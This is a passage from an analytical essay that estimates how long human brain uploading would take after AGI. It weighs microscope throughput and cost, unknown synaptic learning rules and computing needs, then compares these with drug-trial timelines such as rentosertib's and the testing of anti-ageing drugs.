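This estimate depends on two doubtful assumptions, one of which may make it too low and the other too high. It assumes a speed at the top of the realistic range, and at 100 million voxels per second the total would double to 380,000. It also assumes cubic voxels, but a section 30 nanometres thick yields only one layer of voxels, so the scan would need only a third as many and the total would drop to about 63,000.

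Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre with LICONN took 6.5 hours. At that rate, a microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres, and a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. Binder points out that this rate reflects the ordinary microscope used more than the method. A newer microscope, ExA-SPIM, lights up a thin sheet of expanded tissue and photographs it all at once. It records 946 million voxels per second, 56 times LICONN's 17 million, which would reduce the job to about 16,000 microscope-years.

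However, nobody has demonstrated a microscope that is both that fast and sharp enough. In tissue expanded fourfold, ExA-SPIM resolves details about 250 nanometres apart sideways and 750 in depth. With LICONN's 16-fold expansion, the same lens would resolve about 60 by 190 nanometres, which is still too coarse to trace the thinnest axons. A sharper lens is in development. If it performs as expected, it would resolve about 25 nanometres sideways in tissue expanded 24-fold, an expansion that a laboratory method other than LICONN has already achieved. The figure of 16,000 therefore assumes a microscope that looks like a plausible next step but whose performance nobody has measured.

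### What the scan would cost

Binder estimates that scanning a human brain would cost on the order of $100 billion with electron microscopes, or $4 billion with fast expansion microscopy. A table in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) implies higher costs. It lists how many voxels each kind of microscope records per dollar. Its figures are based partly on numbers volunteered by scientists in the field and are meant to be accurate only to the nearest factor of ten. Multi-beam electron microscopes are listed at 10⁹ voxels per dollar, so scanning the 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels in a human brain would cost $1.2 trillion. The best figure for expansion microscopy is 10¹¹, which would lower the cost to $12 billion if the method can resolve synapses.

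For electron microscopy, most of the gap comes from the price of the machine. Kording and colleagues put the cost of running a multi-beam microscope at $575 an hour, so 190,000 scope-years would cost about $960 billion. Binder's $100 billion works out to only $60 an hour. He assumes that instruments cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, plus about the same amount for maintenance over three to five years. At $60 an hour, a microscope would have to cost about $1 million. But the fast multi-beam instruments in the table cost $7 million to $10 million, and at $10 million his method gives about $570 an hour, almost exactly the figure in the table. His estimate in effect assumes the speed of these instruments at the price of a $1 million microscope. Unless multi-beam microscopes become much cheaper to make, a trillion dollars is the better estimate.

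For expansion microscopy, his $4 billion figure is roughly the price of 16,000 microscopes at up to $250,000 each. It excludes operators, tissue processing and data storage. At the table's rate of $125 an hour for this kind of microscope, the same 16,000 microscope-years would cost about $18 billion.

| Method | Voxels per second | Scope-years | Binder's estimate | At the table's hourly costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
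| Multi-beam electron microscope | 200 million | 190,000 | $100 billion | $960 billion |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 17 million | 900,000 | None given | $1 trillion |
| LICONN with optics 56 times as fast | 946 million | 16,000 | $4 billion | $18 billion |

The $12 billion figure is less reliable than its closeness to $18 billion suggests. It comes from an entry of 10¹¹ voxels per dollar that is labeled ExA-SPIM but cites a paper about a different method. The entry that does cite the ExA-SPIM paper is 10¹⁰, which would make a human brain cost $120 billion. The published speed works out to about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ voxels per dollar, or $44 billion for a brain. Most of the difference between $44 billion and $18 billion is due to voxel size, because LICONN's voxels are deeper than they are wide, so the brain contains fewer of them. All of these figures also treat voxels from blurry and sharp microscopes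 as equal, which makes ExA-SPIM look better than it is.

Other estimates vary even more widely. Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse scan by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human brain and tens of billions for each later one, assuming that AI does the proofreading and that equipment costs what it does today. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome argued at the Foresight Institute workshop that a scan of every synapse in a human brain was feasible within a year for less than $100 million. Costs could eventually fall that far, but at 10-nanometre voxels this would require 10¹³ voxels per dollar, a hundred times better than the best entry in the table.

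### What full automation leaves

Even if AI did all the programming, planning and proofreading and directed the laboratory, the chemical preparation would still take time, because fixatives, gels and stains have to soak into the tissue, the gels have to set, and the tissue has to swell. Binder's steps for a single block of tissue add up to only four or five days. He doesn't explain why his minimum is several weeks, but it presumably includes time for fixing a whole brain and for repeated staining.

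Thinner pieces would stain faster, because the time a chemical takes to soak through grows roughly with the square of the thickness. Expansion laboratories typically work with sections 0.05 to 0.07 millimetres thick. Binder assumes blocks one millimetre thick, which a stain could take a couple of hundred times as long to soak through. But cutting each block into thin sections would produce 14 to 20 times as many pieces to handle. Binder estimates that a one-year scan would need 1,000 to 2,000 workers, assuming a couple of hours of handling per block. The true number could be several times higher, unless robots or wider sections reduced the handling.

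That estimate comes from an appendix that Binder prepared with help from Claude. The appendix contains two mistakes. A one-millimetre block expanded 16-fold is 16 millimetres wide, not 16 centimetres, so the laboratory would be processing about 27 litres of gel at any one time instead of 25 to 30 cubic metres. The appendix also allows 6.5 hours to image each cubic millimetre, which is how long LICONN took for a thousandth of that volume. Even with the faster optics, each block would occupy a microscope for about five days. Correcting these mistakes doesn't change the figure of 16,000 scope-years, but it makes the building much smaller and roughly doubles the time each block spends in the laboratory.

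The other large task is building the microscopes. Binder says factories make only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year, so making 16,000 would take decades at today's rate. But the instrument is fairly simple and consists mainly of a laser, lenses, a camera and a precise moving stage. He estimates that the parts would cost $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope at scale and that about 500 people could assemble all 16,000 in a year. He expects the supply of cameras, lasers and stages to be the main limit. This would slow production if human-run suppliers had to expand first.

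Scanning could begin before the last microscope was ready. If a factory delivered 16,000 microscopes a year at a steady rate and each started work immediately, they would complete 16,000 scope-years of imaging in about 17 months. Delivering four times as many per year would only halve this, to about eight and a half months, because the later microscopes would have less time to contribute. The factory would have to grow enormously to cut imaging to a few weeks, when the chemistry would take as long as the scanning.

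The obstacle is either inventing a microscope or making thousands of them, depending on the method. Multi-beam electron microscopes already exist, but a one-year scan would need about 190,000 of them, at up to $10 million each. For expansion microscopy, someone first has to combine LICONN's resolution with ExA-SPIM's speed. This would also reduce the amount of manufacturing, since a microscope that is ten times faster means a tenth as many are needed. A large population of AI engineers should be good at designing faster microscopes, because much of optical design happens on a computer and prototypes are cheap enough to build many at once. They seem more likely to spend a few months designing a better instrument than to order 190,000 of the existing one.

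This weakens the claim that microscopes would delay uploading for long. With a suitable design and a willing funder, the imaging would probably take a year or two, and faster optics or bigger factories would shorten most of that time. But if the design stalls, the only proven methods would need hundreds of thousands of microscope-years and about a trillion dollars, and a shortage of microscopes could delay uploading for many years.

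The number of microscopes needed also depends on what the scan has to record. Binder says that antibodies can mark four to six kinds of protein in one pass and up to 20 over several rounds, and each extra round means imaging the brain again. Four rounds would increase the imaging time from 16,000 scope-years to 64,000. Software that predicts proteins from cell outlines might make some rounds unnecessary, but only for proteins whose positions can be inferred from the outlines. Nobody can say how many rounds a human scan would need until researchers working on functionalization have found which molecules affect how a neuron behaves.

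## Interpreting the scan and running the model

Microscopy would be the last obstacle to uploading only if a powerful enough computer and functionalization, which requires knowing the rules by which neurons respond and change, were ready before the scan. A computer that could run one person's model probably would be ready by then. Whether researchers would know the rules depends mostly on how hard it is to find out how brains learn.

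### Responses and short-term changes

The quickest processes take milliseconds. A neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and in between it leaks back towards a resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, which travels along the axon to other cells. One of the simplest models of this is

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

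where V is the voltage, V₀ is its resting level, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. Whenever V reaches the threshold, the model fires a spike and resets V. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and each incoming signal adds 10 millivolts. Two signals five milliseconds apart bring the voltage to about 18 millivolts above rest, so the neuron fires. If they arrive 20 milliseconds apart, the voltage reaches only about 14 millivolts and the neuron stays silent.

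This model treats the neuron as a single point. More detailed models divide it into compartments, because signals can interact in its branches before they reach the cell body. Binder estimates that adding compartments takes about 100 times as much computing, and nobody knows whether an emulation needs them. He still thinks this part of functionalization is probably tractable. Biologists have tested the equations for decades, and simplified models reproduce the spikes of real neurons where researchers have been able to compare the two.

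Synapses also change with use over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. A synapse that has just sent several signals may run low on the chemical it releases, while other synapses briefly become stronger. A standard model tracks how much of the chemical is available and what fraction each spike releases. If each spike releases half of what is left, three spikes in quick succession release 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the original supply, and then the synapse refills.

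### Learning over hours and days

Lasting memories depend on slower changes. Synapses become durably stronger or weaker over minutes to hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days to weeks. Most brain models leave these changes out and give every synapse a fixed long-term strength.

A model like that can't form memories. Suppose someone tells an emulated woman a visitor's name. Spikes run through the network, and she can repeat the name while that activity lasts. A few minutes later, the activity and the short-term changes have faded. Every synapse is as strong as it was before, so no trace of the name remains. She might still remember her childhood, because the scan recorded the synapses she had when she died. Binder expects such an emulation to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer.

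More scans would not reveal the missing rules, because scanning a brain destroys it. A scan can show that a synapse is 400 nanometres wide, but not whether it was 300 nanometres wide the day before or what made it grow. Researchers could scan half of a group of mice, train the other half before scanning them too, and compare the two. They would learn the average change, but no two mice have matching synapses, so they still wouldn't know how any particular synapse responded to the signals it received. Light microscopes can follow some synapses near the surface of a living brain for days, but not whole circuits at the resolution of a scan. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

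The rules also involve a lot of chemistry. Long-term changes to synapses depend on enzymes, gene activity and the production of new proteins, so anything that affects these, such as hormones, sleep, stress or drugs, also matters. Existing models of learning reproduce what synapses do under particular patterns of laboratory stimulation. Nobody knows whether the models also work for the irregular activity of a brain in everyday life.

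Binder argues that small errors in these learning rules would matter. Antidepressants change how people process emotions, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory, and changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, patients can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, which he takes as evidence that the fast responses are robust. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble someone after years of drug use, recognisable but with a different personality.

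He is probably right that learning is sensitive, but his evidence that the fast responses are robust is weaker. Benzodiazepines act mainly by strengthening the response to an inhibitory signal. That response takes milliseconds, so the drugs' effects suggest that small errors in the fast rules would matter too. A brain injury is also a poor comparison, because the surviving neurons still follow the correct rules, while a mistake in an emulator's rules could affect every neuron.

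### Worms and flies

Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, although it has only about 300 neurons and was the first animal with a connectome, or wiring map. This suggests that an emulation needs much more than a wiring map.

OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, combined the connectome with models of the worm's neurons and muscles. Its virtual worm can crawl, but the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that information flows only from the simulated neurons to the body, so the worm can't yet respond to what it touches or smells. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, also sends sensory information back to the neurons. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one would, but it can't learn. BAAIWorm's developers checked their model neurons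 against electrical recordings for only five representative cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the model works the same way as a real worm.

The worm's connectome is a poor guide to how signals travel. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured the effect for 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they don't connect to. Biologists have identified 461 pairs of these chemicals and their receptors in the worm, but none of the models covered by the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* includes them.

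Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm, but Schons replies that it is unusually hard to record. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. Without recordings, modellers can't set the strengths and speeds that the connectome leaves out.

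The shortage of data is large. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict worm brain activity from recordings of 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Judging by how fast the errors shrank as data were added, accurate predictions over 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

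The evidence from fruit flies is more encouraging. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the complete wiring of the fly's brain, using very simple neurons and a rough guess at the strength of each connection. When they fed a sugar signal into its taste neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, which agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies. They also reproduced a grooming circuit. A good wiring map can evidently explain much of a simple reflex. But most of the simulated neurons didn't fire during the test, and the model doesn't reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

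Nothing published by mid-2026 seems to have changed this picture. During a dispute early in the year over a claimed fly upload, The Verge ran an article headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer". Kording and colleagues cite it as an example of the scepticism that follows when developers announce a result without first agreeing on how to test it. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, reported that scientists expect full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years.

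### Recording whole brains

Modellers need recordings of brain activity to fit the model and to test it. They adjust the model's unknown values until its activity matches some of the recordings, then check whether it predicts the activity in the others.

No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts the best coverage at about 80% for a larval zebrafish, 50% for a worm, 2% for a mouse, 1% for a fruit fly and almost none for a human. Even the zebrafish recordings are slow. One widely used dataset covers about 70,000 neurons for two hours but measures each only once a second, while a spike lasts about a millisecond.

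The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats recording as more fundamentally limited than connectomics. Researchers can divide a dead brain among many microscopes and take as long as they like, but a living brain has to stay intact. Adding machines doesn't help recording much because they can't all reach the same brain. Living tissue scatters light, stronger light heats and damages it, and electrodes have to pierce whatever is in their way.

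The largest recordings measure about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, for a total of 20 million measurements per second. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion per second, which is 700 times as many, and a human brain 17 trillion. According to Kording and colleagues, the amount of data from electrical recordings doubles about every seven years. If optical recordings improved at the same rate, a 700-fold increase would take about 66 years. Schons thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not happen until late this century, if at all.

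AI might speed this up by designing better sensors, but it can't make brain tissue transparent to ordinary light. So anyone who wants to upload a person will almost certainly have to infer from dead tissue how that person's neurons behaved.

### Inferring activity from structure

In March 2026 Kording and colleagues proposed a way to do this, which they call an ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler, by analogy with the software that translates a program into instructions a computer can run. It would estimate the values a simulator needs, such as the strength and speed of each synapse, from an image of brain tissue that shows wiring, cell shapes and important molecules. Each estimate would include a measure of its uncertainty.

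To train the compiler, researchers would first measure how a piece of living tissue responds to light, drugs or genetic changes, then preserve and image the same tissue. Machine learning would find how the images relate to the measured responses. Researchers would not need to record whole brains, because the training examples are individual synapses and cells. Once trained, the compiler could work on any brain with a good enough scan.

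Some of the relationships clearly exist. In some kinds of cell, the size of a synapse and the types of neuron it joins predict much of the variation in its signal strength, and software can use electron microscope images to identify the chemical a synapse releases. Kording and colleagues compare their proposal to AlphaFold, but neuroscience has no archive like the one AlphaFold was trained on. They think a useful archive would need paired measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse and cell, each under several conditions. They also think automated methods are getting fast enough to collect these measurements.

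They want to judge the compiler on experiments left out of its training, with the scoring agreed in advance. It would have to predict how a drug it hasn't encountered changes the signals at a synapse, when a cell fires after one of its channels is blocked, and how a circuit's activity changes when researchers switch some of its neurons on or off. These tests are much harder to pass by accident than matching a recording, because a model with enough adjustable values can fit a recording while being wrong about the causes.

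The retina would be a good place to start, because researchers already know its cell types well and can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out. Kording and colleagues say the programme fails if the method doesn't work even there. The worm offers a second test. If molecular images don't predict its activity better than the wiring alone, more detailed scans may not be worth the effort.

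A compiler that passed both tests could still produce an emulation that doesn't learn correctly. Synapses change according to their recent history, and some of that history may be stored in short-lived chemical changes that no current stain detects or that disappear after death. Kording and colleagues include both problems in a long list of possible limitations. They also don't know whether small errors in billions of neurons would cancel out or add up. Such errors may matter little for a reflex, but an error in a learning rule could accumulate for as long as the emulation runs.

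### The cost of finding the learning rules

Binder considers measuring the learning rules more directly, one neuron at a time. Laboratories would grow human neurons from stem cells in plates with hundreds of small wells, wait one to three months for them to mature, stimulate each one in a chosen way, then fix it and examine its molecules. Fixing kills the neuron, so each measurement shows only one moment. To follow a change over six hours, a laboratory might have to treat six neurons identically and fix one every hour.

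He estimates that each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and use about 60 microscopes for a year. A hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than his $4 billion estimate for the scan, and use about 6,000 microscopes.

Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. Biologists worked out the classic learning curves for single types of synapse from about a hundred recordings. The human brain has somewhere between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron. If it has 1,000, a million measurements would allow 1,000 per type, enough to test ten patterns of stimulation in ten chemical conditions at ten points in time. If the types also affect one another's learning, laboratories would have to test combinations. 1,000 types form about half a million pairs, so a hundred million measurements would allow only 200 per pair.

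Researchers could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse. Binder estimates that each simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, although one simulation shows the whole course of a change and might be worth 10 to 100 physical measurements. Experiments are much cheaper with today's methods, but AI can make simulations more efficient, whereas it can't make neurons mature in a week. Laboratories would still have to grow at least one batch of neurons to check the simulated rules.

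Claude largely wrote the appendices behind these figures and the computing estimates below. The calculations are rough and could easily be several times too high or too low. The number of measurements needed is more uncertain than the price of each. Most of this work would have to be done only once, though, since people differ much more in their wiring than in how their neurons learn.

### Computing and running costs

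Binder starts with a model from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times per second. Running it at the speed of a real brain would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second, 98% of them for synapses. These calculations alone would occupy about 200,000 H100 chips, which would also spend much of their time waiting for data.

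Most of those calculations are unnecessary, because neurons in the outer layer of the brain fire only one to five times a second and nothing reaches a synapse between spikes. If the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, the work per synapse falls several hundredfold. Memory then becomes the main limit. At about 20 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses, the model occupies 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs about 40,000 of them just to store the synapses.

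Binder's full range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips. His central figure is 20,000, which at $2 per chip per hour costs $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. For that figure, he assumes that an emulator can delete the weakest synapses, roughly two-fifths of the total. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and it is risky if the purpose is to preserve someone's memories. Keeping every synapse raises the cost to about $80,000 an hour.

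Binder thinks an emulation could run at up to five times real speed. Each step of the model covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, so at that speed the chips have 20 microseconds to finish it. Calculations for the neurons take about 11, which leaves about nine for everything else, including communication between chips. His estimate may be too optimistic. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips, with guessed wiring and far fewer synapses than a real brain has. According to Schons, the simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed, mainly because the chips were waiting for messages from one another. Binder's estimate is 600 times as fast, and nobody has measured how well his method works across thousands of chips.

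Even a slow emulation would count, though, and there will be plenty of chips. Binder cites a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, and one emulation would need 0.02% of them. Computing is therefore unlikely to delay the first upload unless the model has to include far more chemistry than he assumes. It would be a serious obstacle to running a million copies of the same person, which would take 20 billion chips. For a million different people, scanning would be the greater expense, because each scan would cost $4 billion to $18 billion, enough to run an emulation for 11 to 51 years.

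### Binder's schedule after AGI

Binder expects extremely capable AI to remove almost all of the delays that come from thinking, programming and proofreading. Three physical steps would remain:

- **Functionalization, 3 to 12 months.** If simulations work well, two batches of neurons are enough, one to find the rules and another to check them. If not, he allows three or four batches.
- **Mouse validation, 2 to 4 months.** Researchers scan a mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour with that of the real animal. He expects at least one or two attempts.
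- **Human scan, 2 to 4 months.** This covers preparing the tissue, imaging it and reconstructing the neurons.

The steps mostly have to happen in order, because a mouse emulation needs rules to run on, and nobody would want to destroy a person's brain with an untested method. Together they take 7 to 20 months. Binder considers about six months very optimistic and more than a year realistic, and in his summary he allows for several years.

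The scan comes last in this schedule, but functionalization usually takes longest. Manufacturers can build the microscopes while researchers work on the rules. With the fast expansion microscopes that Binder assumes, a mouse brain takes about seven scope-years, so 80 microscopes could image one in a month. Imaging a human brain in three months would take 64,000. The two earlier steps last 5 to 16 months, so to have the microscopes ready by then, factories would have to make between 48,000 and 154,000 a year, up from a few hundred now. They would also have to start before anyone knew which molecules the scan had to show. If the scan needed four rounds of staining, imaging the brain with the same microscopes would take a year.

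Suppose instead that factories deliver 16,000 microscopes a year from the day AGI arrives. If the rules and the mouse tests take five months, few microscopes are ready by then, so imaging takes about another 13 months and the person's scan is finished after 18. If they take 16 months, many more microscopes are ready, so imaging takes only about seven months and the scan is finished after 23. The extra 11 months delay the scan by only about five, because the factories keep producing microscopes in the meantime.

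The schedule leaves no time to test the human emulation once it is running. Even at five times real speed, it would take ten weeks to check whether someone's memories and personality stay stable for a year. A cautious project might also want to emulate a monkey first.

Its most doubtful assumption is that two to four batches of neurons would be enough. Nobody has found the complete learning rules for even one type of neuron. If the work took ten batches, at three months each, functionalization alone would last two and a half years, however intelligent the AI was.

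### Schons's forecast

Schons expects a much longer wait, but he doesn't assume AGI. If researchers first succeed in emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times as high, and the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50.

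He has considered whether this is too pessimistic given AI. He expects AI to speed up some of the work enormously, but doubts that the gains would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit how fast people can handle tissue, and the practical skills take years to learn. Equipment is expensive, and work on human brains raises ethical questions. Biologists could also find that an accurate model needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

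Robots would eventually ease the shortages of skill and equipment, so the number of dependent steps is a better reason to expect a long delay after AGI. Twenty-four such steps, each with two months of unavoidable laboratory work, would take four years. Binder's schedule has perhaps five to eight steps. Much of the disagreement between the two forecasts comes from this number and from whether AGI arrives at all, and we have no good evidence on how many steps a human emulation would need.

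They also forecast different things. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would represent a typical brain, not a particular person with their memories. Uploading someone would be a further step. Binder thinks the forecast also leaves out learning, although Schons includes changes in wiring among the essential parts of an emulation.

### Which obstacle comes last

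The claim about microscopes holds only under certain assumptions:

| Assumptions | Last obstacle |
|---|---|
| AI gives researchers only modest help | Rules for learning |
| AGI finds the rules in a few rounds, but human-run factories make the microscopes | Microscopes |
| AGI arrives and robots build microscopes quickly | Rules for learning |
| The emulation only has to behave normally for a minute or so | Microscopes |
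| The goal is a million copies of one person | Computing |

Without AGI, the rules for learning are the most likely obstacle. Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for 40 years and still can't emulate the worm. In the main version of Sandberg's simulation, neuroscience arrived last about four times as often as scanning did.

With AGI, it is harder to say whether the microscopes or the learning rules would come last. The microscopes would if a few batches of neurons were enough to find the rules and nobody had started building a large fleet. But once a good design exists, anyone with enough money can order more microscopes, whereas nobody knows how many experiments the learning rules require or whether dead tissue contains all the information needed. If uploading takes ten years after AGI instead of two, the learning rules are the more likely reason.

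## Medicine, nanotechnology, energy and interstellar probes

How long uploading would take after AGI depends mostly on how many rounds of laboratory work it needs. Other technologies that people expect from advanced AI would be delayed for different reasons. Drug developers have to wait for patients to get better or worse. Nanotechnologists lack the tools to make their first tools. Solar power has to supply the energy for its own expansion, and a probe has to cross the space between stars.

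### From target to approved drug

To make a new drug, developers first choose a target, usually a protein that contributes to the disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, then adjust the molecule until it seems safe and effective enough to become a candidate. After safety tests in animals, Phase I trials look for side effects in a few dozen people, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug helps patients, and Phase III trials test whether it does in a larger group. A regulator then decides whether to approve it.

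Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a widely used breakdown of these stages in 2010. Insilico Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Drug Discovery* still uses it to describe the industry. Insilico uses AI to find drugs, and the development of its most advanced one, rentosertib, shows which stages take the most time. This table measures each trial stage from the start of one trial to the start of the next, including any gap between them.

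| Stage | Typical drug (years) | Rentosertib (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Candidate to first human dose | 1 | 0.75 |
| First human dose to start of Phase II | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Start of Phase II to start of Phase III | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Start of Phase III to approval | 4 | 3 to 4 (forecast) |
| Total | 13.5 | 10 to 11 |

AI seems to have saved about three years in discovering rentosertib, but the drug has since moved through development slightly more slowly than is typical. Even instant discovery would have shortened the whole process by only another 18 months. The three-year saving is also uncertain, because other estimates of the typical time to a drug candidate range from 2.5 to 5 years, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18-month figure for rentosertib comes from the industry.

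Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software ranked possible targets using tissue data and published research. Its top choice was TNIK, a protein nobody had studied as a target for this disease. Other software then proposed molecules to block TNIK. The first good ones dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so chemists had to make and test improved versions over several rounds of lab work, even though AI shortened this stage more than any other.

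### What the trials found

Insilico gave the drug to its first eight volunteers in November 2021 and to another 78 in a Phase I trial between February and November 2022. The Phase II trial began in June 2023. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, 22 hospitals in China took nine months to enrol 71 patients, who received a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The last patient finished in August 2024.

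The trial mainly tested safety, and patients on the drug had about as many side effects as those on the placebo. It also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. In the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, that volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the 17 on the placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6).

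*Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* mistakenly calls the 98.4 millilitres a statistically significant improvement over the placebo. That figure is the change from the patients' own starting point. The difference between the two groups is about 119 millilitres, with a range of slightly below zero to about 250, based on a rough calculation from the two groups' intervals. The result is encouraging, since *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* says that patients benefit noticeably from a gain of about 80 millilitres. But the range includes zero, so the drug could still have no effect on breathing.

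Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial, which will treat 320 people for 52 weeks at 47 centres. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. That fits the pace of the Phase II trial, because if each centre enrols patients as quickly as the Phase II hospitals did, enrolment will take about 19 months. The last patient will then need a year of treatment, followed by the analysis and the regulator's review.

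Doubling the number of centres could shorten enrolment by more than nine months, but adding centres wouldn't shorten the year of treatment. The trial measures how fast patients' lung function declines over a year, and a shorter trial couldn't show whether an early improvement lasts.

Some of the other delays look easier to remove. Twenty-five months passed between the last Phase II patient and the first Phase III dose, longer than Insilico took to find the target and design the drug. Analysing results, agreeing a trial design with regulators, manufacturing the drug and raising money can all fill a gap like this, and AI or a richer sponsor could speed up most of them. At least a year of waiting is unavoidable, but much of the decade between target and approval isn't physically necessary.

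### Testing whether people live longer

A drug that slows ageing would take longer to test, because its benefit builds up gradually. Suppose a drug halved the speed of ageing in 70-year-olds. About 2% of people that age die each year, and the risk doubles roughly every eight years. After a year on the drug, patients would be biologically six months younger than without it, and their risk of dying would be only about 4% lower. After five years it would be about 20% lower.

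A one-year trial would need about 3 million participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, whereas a five-year trial would need only about 20,000. A very rich society could run the larger trial and get its answer sooner. But it would still take decades to learn how long people on the drug eventually live, or whether it helps someone who starts taking it at 30.

Researchers therefore want a biomarker, a measurement that changes quickly and predicts the outcome they care about. The leading candidates are ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA or from proteins in their blood. According to *Biological Age, Aging Clocks, and the Interplay with Lymphoid Neoplasms*, an extra five years of clock age over real age is associated with about a 20% higher risk of dying.

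This association doesn't mean that lowering someone's clock age makes them live longer. Grey hair also predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't prolong life. Some of the changes that clocks measure cause damage and others help the body cope with it, so a drug could make a clock read younger by undoing something useful.

The results so far are a good reason for caution. *Rejuvant®, a potential life-extending compound formulation with alpha-ketoglutarate and vitamins* (Demidenko, Barardo and colleagues, 2021) reported that 42 people became eight years younger on one aging clock after taking a supplement for an average of seven months. If clock age determined the risk of dying, the supplement would have cut that risk by about a quarter. But the analysis was retrospective and had no placebo group, and several of the researchers worked for companies that sold the supplement or the test.

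The evidence is better for semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity. In a randomised trial it slowed ageing on several clocks, but *Anti-Obesity Medications in Longevity and Aesthetic Medicine* notes that the analysis was exploratory and that all the patients had HIV and an unusual build-up of fat. Insilico claims that rentosertib lowers biological age on six clocks. The measurements themselves can be unreliable. *Toward actionable interventions in human aging (12th ARDD meeting, 2025)* reports that Ryan Smith of the testing company TruDiagnostic warned of a "reproducibility crisis" caused by technical inconsistencies.

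To show that an aging clock can replace waiting for deaths, researchers would need drugs that change both the clock and how long people live. They could save time by testing stored blood from old trials where deaths are already recorded. That would work for existing drugs, such as statins, but a clock that works for statins could still give wrong predictions for a drug that acts in a completely different way.

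Simulation has a similar problem, because AI could learn from plentiful data on how untreated people age, but nobody has decades of data on people taking a drug that doesn't exist yet. Researchers would have to trust the simulation's predictions of the drug's long-term effects without having checked them. An excellent theory of ageing might justify that trust, but confirming the theory would probably take years of human data.

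### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He expects this progress to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, and possibly double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Even if the treatments worked, nobody would reach 150 within those ten years because of them. At most, there would be good evidence that people were ageing more slowly.

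He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes about a quarter as many patients. He gives the example of the COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial in July 2020 and had a clear answer by November, because 162 of the first 170 participants to fall ill with COVID-19 had received the placebo.

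The trial was fast partly because the vaccine worked extremely well and partly because participants were catching the disease every day. How quickly a trial can show that a drug works depends on whether the drug reverses the disease or only stops it from getting worse. If rentosertib restored a litre of lost lung capacity, a trial of a few dozen patients could show it within weeks. If it only stopped further decline, doctors would have to wait for the untreated patients to get worse. Likewise, if an ageing treatment made a 70-year-old's heart, muscles and immune system work like those of a 40-year-old, the effect would be obvious long before researchers could compare death rates.

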